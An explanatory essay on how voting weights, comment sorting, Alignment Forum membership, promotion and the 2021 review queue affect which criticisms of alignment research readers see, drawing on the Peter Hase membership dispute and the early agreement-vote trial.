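# Agreement voting, inline reactions and Alignment Forum membership: how forum design shapes critique of alignment research

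## The two forums and what makes a critical comment visible

LessWrong is a public discussion site where anyone with an account can post and comment, subject to moderation. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started it in 2009 as a community blog about human reasoning, and artificial intelligence has since become one of its main subjects. The Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, is a narrower site for research on AI alignment, the problem of making very powerful AI systems act according to human values. The nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure runs both sites, which share a codebase and a database. Every post and comment on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, but only selected LessWrong posts and comments appear on the Alignment Forum.

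Researchers use the Alignment Forum for anything from mathematical models of agency to arguments about strategy. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* of August 2021 gives the rule of thumb that a thought you would raise with a colleague in the lab or at a research workshop is also fit to post. By then, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. Before the site existed, much of the field's thinking passed by word of mouth. Lightcone Infrastructure recalls that in 2017 a newcomer relying on public material could hardly learn the subject, or needed more than 200 hours, because so much depended on private conversations with a few core researchers. Objections presumably spread the same way. Once the research moved to a forum, readers could also object to it publicly in the comments below.

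The builders meant the forum to take over work that journals do elsewhere. Among its advantages they listed immediate publication and "distributed rating of quality", which they glossed as peer review. In a journal, an editor picks a few referees, who read a paper before the public does and can delay it until the author answers them. On the forums, the post usually comes out first, and readers may then write objections and vote on each other's. Comments therefore serve as referee reports, and votes replace the editor's judgement of how seriously to take them. This form of review is weaker because nobody has to review a given post and no author has to reply. An editor also sees each referee's report whatever the other referees think of it, whereas a comment's place on the page depends on the votes of earlier readers.

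This arrangement matters a lot if Eli Rose is right that the two sites are the main place on the public internet for in-depth discussion of AI safety research agendas. Rose, a grantmaker at the foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), had worked on past grants to Lightcone Infrastructure, which reprinted the remark in a fundraising appeal in December 2025. Rose is therefore a sympathetic source, but disclaimed any personal sense of debt to the site.

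### Karma, strong votes and sorting

Readers vote comments up or down, and a comment's running total is its karma. The site's advice is to vote up what you want to see more of and vote down what you want to see less of. Users also have a karma score, the sum of the karma on everything they have written, which determines how much their own votes count. Clicking casts a normal vote, while clicking and holding casts a strong vote, which counts for more as the voter's karma grows. The figures below come from a fuller table by the LessWrong developer jimrandomh.

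| Voter's karma | Normal vote (points) | Strong vote (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

The weight of a strong vote rises quickly at first and then slowly: 1,000 karma gives a user a strong vote of 6 points, and a 16-point vote takes 500 times as much. But one strong downvote from a user with 10,000 karma still cancels the normal upvotes of nine newcomers. The argument for the weighting is that elsewhere on the internet, new arrivals decide the score of anything that gets popular. Some users trust the scores less because of it, since little except restraint stops a user with high karma from strong-voting on everything. When someone criticizes alignment research, long-standing, well-liked users therefore have a disproportionate influence on the comment's score, and they may well be the people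 whose shared assumptions the critic wants to attack.

Karma then affects the order of comments on the page. LessWrong's *LW Update 2018-08-03* (2018) describes how the software chooses that order. It first uses any order the reader has picked for the page, then any default that belongs to the page, then the reader's saved preference. If there are none of these, it puts the highest karma first. Very old posts, from before the site had nested replies, show the oldest comments first by default. Replies sit beneath the comment they answer, so a whole exchange moves up or down with the comment that began it. In the site's early years, a comment that fell below −4 also collapsed, and readers had to click to see it.

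A comment's visibility depends on its timing as well as its merit. *New “Best” comment sorting system*, a post recommending an alternative order that Reddit had developed, describes the flaw in sorting by raw score. Early comments get votes first and stay on top, while a good comment that arrives late sits near the bottom, where few people see it and can upvote it. This particularly disadvantages criticism, because a careful objection to a technical post takes longer to write than a compliment. Established users also get a head start, because the software automatically upvotes each new comment on its author's behalf, using that author's own vote weight.

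The design features that make a comment visible matter more as the site gets more content. Lightcone Infrastructure reported that the amount of new content had more than tripled in 2025, and that much of it broke the site's policy on AI-generated text. The front page's plain list of recent comments no longer worked even for a staff member who reads LessWrong for about two hours a day, so the team replaced it with a feed meant to predict what each reader wants.

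### One number for two judgements

A single score cannot show separately whether a critical comment is well argued and whether it is right. Suppose ten people vote on a comment carefully arguing that a popular research method cannot work. Four upvote it because they admire the argument, and six downvote it because they think the conclusion is wrong. If each vote counts for one point and the author's own vote is excluded, the comment scores −2. A hasty sneer at the same method, with one upvote and three downvotes, also scores −2. A reader who skips comments with negative scores will miss both.

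LessWrong's users saw the difficulty early and argued about what a vote should mean. In *Positivist's guide to voting*, CannibalSmith proposed that readers upvote whatever they wanted to see at the top of the page, with a matching rule for downvotes. Another user replied that if everyone did this, nearly all comments would drop below −4 and be hidden, because most readers want only a few at the top. Others in the thread noticed that people often voted to correct the total, pushing a comment that seemed overrated back towards neutral and no further, so a score depended partly on what it was when each voter arrived. One participant was already leaning towards separate votes for quality and agreement, but the site had no programmer available.

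An example from those early discussions shows the appeal of having two votes. A well-argued defence of theism could receive upvotes and disagreement, while an off-topic comment that "physicalism is true" could receive downvotes and agreement.

Yudkowsky was more worried about people downvoting too little. In *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, he argued that online communities die when their members hesitate to act against bad contributions. He urged readers to trust themselves and downvote comments that seemed low-quality, even if they feared they merely disliked the conclusion. He had a point, since noise buries good criticism too. But readers who stop checking whether they merely dislike a conclusion will sometimes downvote out of disagreement, which hurts people with unpopular views.

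In June 2012, witzvo's *Proposal* (2012) suggested a smaller change, which was to show upvotes and downvotes separately. A comment with six upvotes and three downvotes appeared as 3, the same as a comment with three upvotes and no downvotes. witzvo, a newcomer to the site, thought the mixed cases were the most important to get right. The user wedrifid objected that downvotes catch the eye more than upvotes do, and that the net total let him pretend fools and committed rivals weren't there. Another objector expected visible downvotes to encourage factions, complaints and timid commenting, and to lead people to vote more on agreement and less on quality. A third user opposed withholding information from everyone just because some people might react badly to it.

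I doubt the change would have done much for the careful critic at −2.

 A reader who saw "+4, −6" would learn that people disputed the comment, but not whether they disputed its care or its conclusion.

Users also worried that voting would affect who stayed on the site. One argued in a later exchange that votes act as rewards and punishments, so people who vote by agreement reward common views and punish uncommon ones, and the site drifts towards an echo chamber. An author in a related discussion found it especially frustrating to see a poor objection to a crude version of a post score higher than the post itself. By that account, a single score can make weak criticism more visible and strong criticism less visible, depending on whether the critic's conclusion is popular. The person who had started the discussion thought such authors exaggerated, because many of the posts they described as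 badly received had ended with positive scores.

In 2022, a commenter on the EA Forum, a sister site for the effective altruism movement, worried about a pattern familiar from large Reddit communities, in which people who disagree with the consensus get many downvotes and leave. All of this evidence consists of impressions from people who stayed, so it excludes anyone who had already left over downvotes.

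Not everybody accepted that readers judge a comment's value separately from whether they agree with it. An early LessWrong user held that the two are linked in any reader's mind, since a comment has little value if the idea it conveys seems silly. A commenter on the EA Forum could not imagine strongly disagreeing with something and still wanting more people to see it. If most voters think this way, their agreement votes will mostly match their votes on a comment's value.

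### Who can criticise, and who sees it

The developers later changed the forums in three ways that affect criticism. In 2018 they restricted direct commenting on the Alignment Forum to approved members, who could also promote other people's comments to it. In 2022 they added a separate vote for agreement, and in 2023 they let readers attach named reactions to individual claims. For each feature, we can ask who can criticise through it and who sees the criticism.

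A comment can be easy to find on LessWrong but hidden by default on the Alignment Forum. Anyone with a LessWrong account can comment on LessWrong, where a comment's karma determines how high it appears. The Alignment Forum keeps a separate karma score and by default shows only its own comments. A comment appears there if its author is a member, or if a member or an administrator has let it through. To see the other LessWrong comments, Alignment Forum readers have to choose a sorting option, which the developers announced in LessWrong's August 2018 update, and they still cannot vote on those comments from the Alignment Forum. A critic with no standing in the field can therefore publish an objection within minutes of a post going up, but researchers who read the post on the Alignment Forum may never see it.

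## 2018 to 2020: only members comment on the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum replaced a smaller site that had also tried to let outsiders into a specialist discussion without lowering its quality. In March 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the mathematics of alignment, opened its Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum to new contributors. Many of the site's early users came from LessWrong or a closed email group on decision theory, according to *Welcome, new contributors!*, and MIRI wanted newcomers to be able to find the site and join it. To filter contributions, the organisers planned to hide an outsider's link or comment from the public until two members had liked it.

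By 2018 that site had become difficult to maintain, and it covered only one approach to alignment. The LessWrong team built a broader replacement on LessWrong's software. Raymond Arnold, one of the developers, presented a test version in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, arguing that alignment researchers had some needs "best met with a semi-private forum". The EA Forum's wiki entry *AI Alignment Forum* dates the test version to 10 July 2018 and the full launch to 29 October. LessWrong's lead developer, Oliver Habryka, also wanted the site to make it easier for new people to start technical alignment research, which he described as a core goal of the design in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018).

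The commenting rule was a compromise between these two aims. Anyone could read the Alignment Forum, but only members could write on it, and everyone else could discuss the same posts on LessWrong. At launch the forum had between 50 and 100 members. Most worked at or with a handful of organisations such as MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and research centres at Oxford and Berkeley. The forum's launch FAQ said that the number would grow "rarely and slowly".

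### What happens to a comment

Suppose a member and a doctoral student who is not a member find the same gap in an argument on the Alignment Forum.

When a member comments with an objection to a post, the comment appears on the Alignment Forum at once. It also appears on LessWrong, marked to show where it came from.

The student can log in to the Alignment Forum with a LessWrong account but cannot comment there, so the student comments on the LessWrong version of the post. LessWrong readers see the objection immediately and can vote on it or answer it. On the Alignment Forum, the comment stays out of the default view until somebody promotes it. Only administrators could promote comments during the test period, but according to the launch FAQ, every member could do so after that. A promoted comment appears on both sites and still belongs to the student, who can now answer members' replies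 directly on the Alignment Forum without becoming a member.

Promotion therefore adds a second audience without removing the first. Because members' comments go to LessWrong too, Habryka later called the Alignment Forum's content "a strict subset" of LessWrong's. This meant the Alignment Forum's standards could be stricter than LessWrong's but never looser. Its members also could not use it to talk out of LessWrong readers' sight, so the forum was semi-private only in who could write on it.

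The system also depended on people remembering to use it. At launch, one member who commented through GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, complained about having to go to LessWrong afterwards and move each comment to the Alignment Forum by hand.

By late 2019 a LessWrong comment could also reach the Alignment Forum without anyone deciding to promote it. If a member replied to the comment from the Alignment Forum, the software promoted it along with the reply. A member of the site's team guessed that most promoted comments got there because someone wanted to answer them. This helps critics who get an answer, but an objection that every member ignores stays on LessWrong. Members may ignore one because it is bad, because it is awkward, or because they never saw it.

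### Whose votes count

The Alignment Forum has separate karma, which comes from a much smaller group of voters than LessWrong's. It counts only the votes of members and of LessWrong users who have had at least one post or comment promoted. The student in the example would therefore gain a vote on the Alignment Forum when the objection was promoted, but not the right to comment freely.

LessWrong readers see two scores. The larger number combines karma from both sites, and the smaller one, beside the Greek letter omega, gives Alignment Forum karma alone. Alignment Forum readers see only the forum's own score. *Alignment Newsletter #31* (Shah, 2018), which told readers about the launch, has 17 points on LessWrong and 7 on the Alignment Forum. Arnold said the scores were kept separate so that the forum's karma would be closer to what technical researchers thought.

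The Alignment Forum's separate score can help or hurt a critic. If LessWrong's general readers downvote a technically sound objection, their votes don't lower its score on the Alignment Forum. But a critic who disputes something most members believe faces a smaller and probably more like-minded group of voters. One researcher who posted on the forum reviewed its last twenty or so posts and judged that, excluding the newsletters and a retrospective, they all came from a single viewpoint. This is one person's classification of a small sample, but it suggests that a critic with a different viewpoint would have found few sympathetic voters.

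Some LessWrong users disliked the arrangement from the start. A commenter on Arnold's announcement hated the "explicit status stratification" of giving special marks and votes to people whom moderators had approved, and asked the team at least to hide the distinction from everyone else, but rather liked the idea of LessWrong as a collection of special-purpose forums. Another user imagined a design in which all readers could invent their own karma scores and restrict the site to the people they chose. The Alignment Forum would then be one such filter among many.

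A third commenter asked whether Alignment Forum authors would mostly ignore replies on LessWrong. The answer was that most would probably check them, though with less interest than they gave members' comments. Early feedback partly supported this, since authors asked for an easier way to find the LessWrong comments. The sorting option added in August 2018 gave them one.

### Why the builders closed the comments

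Habryka explained the reasons most fully in 2021, in replies under *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*. When the team consulted researchers before the launch, there was "almost universal consensus" that they would not take part in an open online forum, because nearly all such forums were so poor. For these researchers, the closed comments were almost the whole point of the new site. They could expect its posts and comments to be worth their time, and they could link to a page without worrying about what strangers had written underneath.

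The second reason for joining the two sites was to get enough people to take part. Earlier alignment forums had usually failed because they had too few participants, and it is hard to get anyone to check several websites regularly. Many of the researchers the team most wanted were already reading LessWrong. Habryka expected that, without the link to LessWrong, the Alignment Forum would have failed in the same way.

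These reasons are slightly at odds, because many of the researchers who reportedly would not join an open forum were frequent visitors to LessWrong, which was one. Perhaps they were happy to read an open forum but did not want to answer whoever commented, in which case closing the comments while leaving the posts public was sensible. Habryka's account does not settle this, as it dates from three years after the launch and gives no figure for how many researchers the team consulted.

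The launch FAQ reports a survey of people invited to the test version. The team asked whether the connection with LessWrong would make them contribute more or less, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 meant that it did not matter. Of the 34 who responded, only one answered below 3. The median was 3 and the mean 3.7. The link to LessWrong therefore put off hardly any of the respondents, but the question concerned a forum whose comments were already closed to outsiders, so the survey does not show how many would have left if anyone could comment.

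The same early users apparently wanted criticism of the field's direction about as much as they wanted new results. They rated how often they would like to see various kinds of post, with 4 out of 5 meaning once every week or two if they saw one post a day. New theoretical work averaged 4.4, new machine-learning work 4.2, and informal discussion of research methods, background assumptions and the reasons for pursuing one agenda over another 4.1.

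During the test period, the participants in a MIRI summer programme spent a day writing up their ideas for the forum. The organisers had them post everything at once, partly so that they would comment on each other's work, but the participants commented less than the organisers had hoped. Other readers complained that so many posts in one day were hard to digest.

The forum did eventually attract enough people. The 34 respondents' predictions of their own activity added up to about one post and three comments a day. By August 2021, the forum had averaged roughly two posts and nine comments a day since its launch. That average includes work promoted from LessWrong, so the connection between the sites was working as Habryka wanted.

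The team had considered admitting outsiders through trial memberships, but nearly everyone it consulted expected people to feel disappointed or angry when a trial ended without an invitation. It had also considered a queue in which moderators would approve each submission before anyone else saw it, but this would have taken a lot of staff time and could have left authors waiting days for a first response. Under the arrangement the team chose, a non-member's comment could get an answer on LessWrong within minutes.

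Someone else who had helped with the design explained why it leaned towards exclusion. It was hard to tell in advance who would make a suitable member, so the bar was high and the criteria were vague. To compensate, the designers tried to make membership matter as little as possible, hoping that outsiders would be content to post on LessWrong and wait for promotion. This person also thought it would be much easier to open a closed forum later than to close an open one, which would mean deciding whom to remove. That is a reasonable argument for starting out closed, but it is a weaker argument for staying closed once LessWrong has provided some years of evidence about what outsiders write.

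### Members as curators

Habryka compared membership to editing or reviewing for a journal, or sitting on a conference committee. The comparison makes sense because a member can put other people's work in front of the forum's readers. Publishing on the Alignment Forum did not require membership, and most users with posts there were not members. The administrators had to trust a member's judgement of other people's work as well as the quality of the member's own. A good researcher might therefore fail to qualify, and a critic without membership might still reach the forum's readers if a member vouched for the criticism.

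But unlike editors, members were not assigned comments to assess and did not have to explain why they had passed one over. According to Habryka, a few members did almost all the promoting and most did very little. One member had occasionally promoted comments but never anyone else's post, and was surprised to hear curation described as something members did. Members could also decide whether to promote criticism of their own research, a conflict of interest that a journal would normally try to avoid. Any other member could promote the criticism instead, but this safeguard worked only if one of them happened to read it on LessWrong.

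Issa Rice, who wrote about alignment on LessWrong without being a full member of the Alignment Forum, described how the membership system affected an author in the forum's open thread for October 2019. Only one of Rice's posts, a comparison of decision theories, had reached the Alignment Forum. Rice thought others belonged there more because they made new claims or encouraged other people to make them. One was a question posted on 21 September about the differences between several similar approaches to alignment. Rohin Shah, the researcher behind the newsletter, had answered it and was one of the few people who could have promoted it.

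Rice asked the team to explain how it chose posts or to give authors more control over the choice. Failing that, Rice wanted it to remove all of Rice's work from the Alignment Forum, since the profile there would mislead people about what Rice had done. The problem was that when a post was not chosen, Rice could not tell whether every moderator had read it and decided against it or nobody had got round to it.

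The team replied that the second explanation was more likely. One person who could promote posts admitted to doing it "pretty haphazardly" and could not remember ever promoting a post they had not already known about. An administrator preparing to take on the job also acknowledged that, for a period, nobody had been actively promoting content or adding members. The absence of a post or comment from the Alignment Forum was therefore poor evidence of its quality. Researchers who read only the Alignment Forum and saw no objections could not infer that outsiders had none, or even that a member had considered and dismissed outsiders' objections.

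The reply also showed that promotion was more restricted than the launch FAQ had implied. Any member could promote a comment, but only eight people could promote a post, including Shah, Habryka, and Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI. Other members could suggest posts for promotion. These suggestions usually went to an administrator called Vaniver, who had the final say. Many more people could therefore promote an outsider's criticism if it was a comment than if it was a full post.

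According to the current FAQ, all members can promote both posts and comments. As of November 2026, the AI Alignment Forum page *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* still puts membership at 50 to 100 and says members can post and comment without review. Non-members have been able to submit work directly since August 2021, when the team opened a review queue after a public complaint about how it chose members.

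## 2021: the complaint about membership and the review queue

On 4 June 2021, Peter Hase complained on LessWrong that the Alignment Forum had never answered his three applications for membership. Hase was a doctoral student working on interpretability, the study of how machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. His post, *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, drew 43 comments, including several long replies from Habryka. By the end of August, the forum's team had opened a review queue for outsiders.

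### Three applications

In August 2020 Hase began a review of interpretability research that grew to cover 70 papers. Owen Shen, who was already a member of the Alignment Forum, joined him, and they finished it the following April. Hase applied for membership twice in 2020, adding details of his research and his doctorate the second time, but got no answer. In December Shen contacted a moderator for him. The moderator suggested posting the review on LessWrong and letting the team promote it, but they declined because Shen could post it on the Alignment Forum directly. Hase's third application also got no answer. They learned only in the week before publication, when Shen asked again, that people usually became members by posting on LessWrong until the team invited them.

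Shen published the review and the moderators added Hase as co-author. Hase could not reply to comments on the Alignment Forum version, so Shen handled the comments, corrections and updates. A week or two later, Shen asked whether the review had changed the team's mind about membership, and a moderator replied that it had not. Nobody on the team had the job of inviting members at the time. The moderator did not want to decide alone and was too busy to look into it for several weeks.

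Habryka apologised and gave several explanations, the first of which was a bug. The software let a post's main author, but not its co-authors, answer comments on the Alignment Forum without being a member. Habryka promised to write a fix that night. In the meantime, Hase could have replied on LessWrong, and Habryka said a relevant, high-quality reply usually reached the Alignment Forum within a day.

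The second was that Shen had contacted the moderator, Ben Pace, through Facebook Messenger, and Pace took the messages for an informal chat among friends. Requests sent through the site's help button usually got an answer within 24 hours. Hase had not known the button opened a chat, and Shen had disabled it years earlier.

The last explanation was that the team had never intended to reply to applications, though Hase had reasonably assumed it would. On the form, the team warned applicants that the forum accepted very few new members, and it invited them to link to their work. The team then consulted the forms when it next chose people to invite. Habryka suggested that "information submission" might be a better name than "application".

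Hase had a way to get his replies onto the Alignment Forum and heard about it before the review came out, so the forum did not quite silence him. But he heard about it through a friend who was already a member, and an applicant without such a friend would have had only the form.

Hase also asked whether his record was good enough for membership. Habryka answered that the team had considered it and decided it was not, although the review was "great". Hase would need more highly relevant papers or excellent references. But Habryka conceded that the moderators might have a blind spot about interpretability. Researchers in that area could publish in ordinary computer-science venues, so much of their work appeared where the moderators weren't looking. He thought the policy might well change, and that he would then feel silly for having turned Hase down.

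Others had already found the membership standard unclear. In *How does one get invited to the alignment forum*, a newly approved member asked a moderator why they had been approved, because other people wanted to know what got someone approved. The moderator had gone through some old applications before an event and approved three or four people. The expected ways to become a member were writing LessWrong comments that members promoted, attending an event whose participants the team wanted as members, or being known to the moderator for good alignment work. Moderators are unlikely to recognise the name of a critic from a neighbouring field, however good the criticism is.

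### Whom the closed comments kept out

Hase mainly objected that the forum was excluding people who would have contributed usefully. He accepted a standard for membership, even a high one, but complained that for more than six months an arbitrary person on the internet had no working way to meet it.

Habryka replied that researchers had agreed to take part because the comments were closed to outsiders, who could still comment through LessWrong. He said most comments by academics would reach the Alignment Forum quickly. Hase doubted that anyone knew how many good contributions the system missed. Neither had figures, which would be hard to get because there is no record of researchers who give up on commenting.

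One commenter in the thread imagined a researcher who knew little about the community, followed a link to the Alignment Forum and found that they couldn't comment. The commenter thought this researcher probably wouldn't think of going to LessWrong, and might feel that commenting there was low-status and unlike a real academic discussion. The commenter had themselves used the Alignment Forum for some time without realising that members regularly promoted comments from LessWrong.

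A bug made this worse. Visitors who had not logged in saw a comment box at the bottom of each Alignment Forum post. If they wrote an objection and tried to submit it, they had to log in. If they then logged in with a non-member's account, the box disappeared, and they had no obvious way to recover what they had written. Habryka called this a terrible experience and said he would fix it. Steven Byrnes, who posted on the Alignment Forum, had been planning to work around the problem by ending posts likely to attract outside readers with an email link and a link to the LessWrong comments, so that those readers could respond.

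Another participant could not see why anyone was confused, since the forum's only permanently pinned post explained the rules. A member replied that they had read plenty of posts on the site and never noticed that one. Several people argued that the site should explain the rules when someone tries to sign up or comment. That seems right, especially for critics, who have usually come to answer a particular post and have little reason to study the rules first.

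### What other researchers would think

Hase also worried about the field's reputation. He said that most AI researchers still saw concern about the long-term dangers of AI as a fringe belief, and that candidates for professorships avoided the subject in their job talks because they thought they would lose an offer over it. He expected such people to take the field even less seriously if they learned that its main forum was closed to them. He also warned against giving the impression of an "old boys' club", since membership depended so heavily on trust.

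Hase had not wanted his review to appear only on LessWrong, because he thought of it as a forum about rationality and expected most newcomers to see it the same way. He predicted that other researchers would react badly to hearing that they could join a discussion of AI safety only by posting on a rationality forum and hoping that somebody promoted the post. He also feared that the public controversy around Scott Alexander, a blogger whose essays LessWrong featured, could make AI safety a partisan issue.

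Habryka accepted that the association with LessWrong carried some risk, and said the team had discussed it at length before the launch. He still opposed a separate website, partly because the team lacked the staff to run one. He conceded less to the complaint that the forum was closed, arguing that closed discussion was normal in academia and that alignment researchers held far more of their discussion in public than researchers in almost any other field. He asked which other fields had a comparable forum without very high standards for membership.

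### Readable and writable

Hase and Habryka partly meant different things by "closed". Hase meant that an ordinary researcher had no way to become a member and join the discussion directly. He took Habryka to mean that a comment had to be very good before it appeared. By Hase's definition, academic discussion is open, because anyone can submit a paper to a journal or conference, and anyone whose paper is accepted can attend and talk to the other researchers. He had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference and discuss it there than to get his post onto the Alignment Forum.

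Habryka thought the Alignment Forum compared well with journals and conferences. Journals don't usually have comments, and responding to a published paper is close to impossible, whereas anyone could respond to an Alignment Forum post on LessWrong within minutes. Conferences allow discussion, but people without an academic background find them much harder to get into than a website. He said the fair test was whether outsiders could submit posts or comments, not whether they could become members.

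Rohin Shah, whom Hase credited with the point, thought that how closed the forum seemed depended on what one compared it with. Anyone may submit a paper to a journal, so the Alignment Forum's explicit policy looked more closed by comparison. But researchers at a conference also talk among themselves, usually in private, and a forum that publishes such conversations is unusually open. Academics who did not follow the forum would probably compare it with journals first. That comparison suited Hase's case, because his review was close to a survey article that a journal might have published.

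One commenter then suggested dropping the word "closed" and asking instead who can read the discussion and who can write in it. The Alignment Forum had clearly made alignment research more publicly readable than academic research. Whether it was also more publicly writable depended on whether posting on LessWrong counted as submitting to the Alignment Forum. Before the thread, the commenter would not have counted it, because nobody seemed to be making a considered decision about each LessWrong post. After reading Habryka's explanations, the commenter did count it and judged the forum more writable than academia, but still expected academics to disagree.

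The commenter's first instinct was better, at least for 2021. An editor has to accept or reject a submitted paper, but nobody on the Alignment Forum had to accept or reject a LessWrong comment, so an outsider's objection could go unread by everyone able to promote it. Habryka is right that journals are worse at publishing replies to earlier papers. LessWrong was therefore the better place to put an objection on the public record, though a critic who wanted a guaranteed reading was better off writing a paper.

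A planned alignment journal is meant to address the same weakness of forums. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, the journal's managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, argue that forums avoid the slowness of journals but generally do so "at the expense of quality certification and institutional legitimacy". They add that when readers choose what to review, trends and hype can draw attention away from work that needs it. The journal would pay named reviewers, who would also write a summary of each paper for readers. The editors hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, whereas a forum post can receive objections on its first day but may receive none.

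### Waiting and hoping

One of Hase's central complaints was that outsiders who posted on LessWrong could only hope that a member noticed their post. They did not know what standard the member would apply or what to do if nothing happened. He asked for a way to request promotion and for a reason if a request was refused.

Habryka could offer the first immediately. An author whose work had not appeared on the Alignment Forum after a day could ask about it through the help button, and the team would say within another 24 hours whether it would promote the work. He received one or two such requests a month and could easily handle ten times as many. Giving reasons would take more work, and he estimated that feedback on every piece of content would occupy two or three full-time employees. The team could accept or reject content without explanation, but he expected that to make people angrier and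 make them feel more powerless.

Hase pointed out that, to an outsider, the forum already accepted and rejected without explanation. He could not see why a one-sentence reason would make anyone angrier than no reason, as long as the team said in advance not to expect more. This was a strong reply. A compromise also seemed possible, because Habryka's larger number covered all content and his smaller one covered only people who asked. The team might manage to explain the few decisions people asked about, even if it could not explain them all.

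They disagreed about trial memberships for similar reasons. Habryka said that people hate having something taken away. He recalled doing internships where he knew a job offer was very unlikely, but still felt frustrated with the organisation when none came. Hase found this plausible, but he instinctively distrusted communities that would not offer trials, because the refusal made him wonder whether they were healthy enough to grow, or wanted to. Habryka was worried about the people a trial would disappoint, while Hase was worried about people who would never apply because there was no trial, and moderators are much less likely to hear from them.

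Much of the difficulty arose because membership combined the right to comment with the right to promote. Habryka justified the high standard for membership mainly by the right to promote. By his own account, a few members did almost all the promoting, but he said the team still had to be careful because every member could promote a great deal. As a result, someone like Hase, who wanted to take part in the discussion, had to qualify for an editorial job that most members barely did. The forum could have let more people comment without letting them promote anything, although the researchers who valued the closed comments might have objected to that too.

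Someone who had helped design the forum wrote that the current system was clearly not working. After reading the discussion, they were fairly convinced that the forum should be more open in Hase's sense, but they did not know how to do that without a lot of extra work.

### The review queue

Early in the thread, Habryka argued against a submission queue because authors might spend dozens of hours on a post before learning that the forum did not want it, a complaint he had also heard about journals. He preferred to give people some response before they had invested much. Later, he drafted a queue that addressed this objection by publishing every submission on LessWrong immediately, so that even authors the Alignment Forum rejected would have readers, votes and perhaps some answers.

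Under the draft, non-members who logged in to the Alignment Forum would see buttons for submitting a post or comment. The site would explain the process, publish the submission on LessWrong and take the author to it there. A badge visible only to the author would show that the submission was awaiting review. An administrator would decide within three business days and give a short reason for any rejection. Habryka thought the team could probably manage this but said he would reverse the change if it could not. He also considered letting authors choose to have a submission appear on the Alignment Forum or nowhere, but decided that would be messy.

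The version that opened in August 2021 was close to the draft. According to the AI Alignment Forum's FAQ, a decision takes up to three days, and a rejected author receives an explanation of at least one sentence. In *AF Non Member Submission Success*, the message shown after a submission, Ruben Bloom tells authors that they can follow pending submissions on their profile page. The site also shows non-members a notice about the process, which answers the complaint that nobody reads the manual.

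| A non-member's comment | Before August 2021 | Under the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Where the author can write it | LessWrong | LessWrong or the Alignment Forum |
| Appears on LessWrong | At once | At once |
| Who can let it onto the Alignment Forum | A member or administrator who notices it | The same people, plus a required review if the author submitted it on the Alignment Forum |
| Deadline for a decision | None | Three days for submitted comments |
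| Reason for rejection | None required | At least one sentence for submitted comments |

The queue gave critics most of what Hase had asked for. An outsider who submits an objection on the Alignment Forum no longer has to know a member and should get a decision, with a reason if the objection is rejected. But this covers only comments submitted on the Alignment Forum. An objection written on LessWrong still depends on someone noticing it, and anyone who wants the team to consider a post they have already published there has to write to the team.

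Reviewers may also favour comments that have already attracted attention. According to the FAQ, administrators use the response on LessWrong to help them decide, and a submission that several members are discussing is probably a good fit. That is sensible if members discuss the best objections, but if they ignore one because it comes from an unfamiliar field or attacks something they all take for granted, the lack of discussion will also count against it in review. The FAQ doesn't mention an appeal.

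One participant had suggested that members share the reviewing, as users do on the programming site Stack Overflow. Habryka wanted the team to do the reviewing first, to learn what problems came up, and to consider volunteers some months later. Few members promoted anything, so relying on volunteers might not have spread the work very widely.

Immediate publication on LessWrong has exceptions too. In *Issue with AI alignment diversity of opinions as competetive*, a newcomer describes trying to publish a first post about alignment. A moderator did not expect to approve any version of it as a first post, and the newcomer was banned after raising the matter in an open thread. This is only the newcomer's account, and a reader who looked at the rejected post found it very hard to follow. A moderator's proposal in *LW team is adjusting moderation policy* would have limited new users by default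 to one comment a day and one post a week, with more for those who received upvotes. Under that limit, a new user could raise an objection but would have little room to defend it. Even as a proposal, it shows that LessWrong cannot be an unlimited outlet for everyone the Alignment Forum turns away.

### The rules in late 2026

The membership page still described the August 2021 rules in November 2026. Working on alignment professionally does not qualify someone for membership, "even if you are doing really great work". The AI Alignment Forum is likely to invite people only after several existing members are excited to see their work. People usually join by contributing consistently on LessWrong and having members promote that work. An independent board, which includes representatives of major alignment organisations, oversees important decisions about the forum.

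This is clearer than anything Hase could find in 2020. He had also suggested publishing acceptance rates or examples of records that had earned membership, and the page contains neither. The requirement that members be excited about someone's work is also awkward for critics, because a researcher who mainly finds faults in members' work has to excite those same members.

The figure of 50 to 100 members probably dates from 2021, because the page it appears on still describes the forum as nearing its third birthday and lists Open Philanthropy under its old name. The figure therefore does not indicate whether membership has grown since. The page also gives no numbers for submissions, acceptances or waiting times, so readers cannot judge from it how well the queue works.

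Readers have told the team that parts of the page are out of date. One pointed out that the recommended introductory reading included nothing on interpretability, Hase's own subject. Someone replied that the page needed an update, that they planned to spend more time on the Alignment Forum soon, and that they would probably use any replacement paragraph a reader sent. The forum still had the old reading list in September 2026.

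The queue does not seem to have become widely known either. After it opened, one LessWrong user complained of not even being allowed to post on the Alignment Forum. In the same discussion, a member of the team wrote that the field had grown far beyond the group they had built the site for. They expected that within months they would rename the forum, start a broader one or close it. In November 2026 the forum was still running under its original name.

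## 2021 to 2022: agreement gets its own vote

In late 2021, a few months after the review queue opened, the LessWrong team began testing alternatives to the single karma vote. The queue had changed who could get an objection onto the Alignment Forum, but readers still had to use one vote to show both how good they thought an objection was and whether they agreed with it.

### A trial on one thread

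The team first tried two votes on the comments under a post by Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, which discussed psychosis and suicides among named people. Voters used the "overall" vote to show whether they wanted to see more comments like this one, and the "agreement" vote to show whether they shared the comment's position. Only the overall vote affected the order of the comments and their authors' karma.

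One reader thought the subject was too serious for a software experiment. The team had asked Taylor beforehand, and someone defending the choice replied that the experiment was meant for threads like this one, because they tended to go badly with only one kind of vote.

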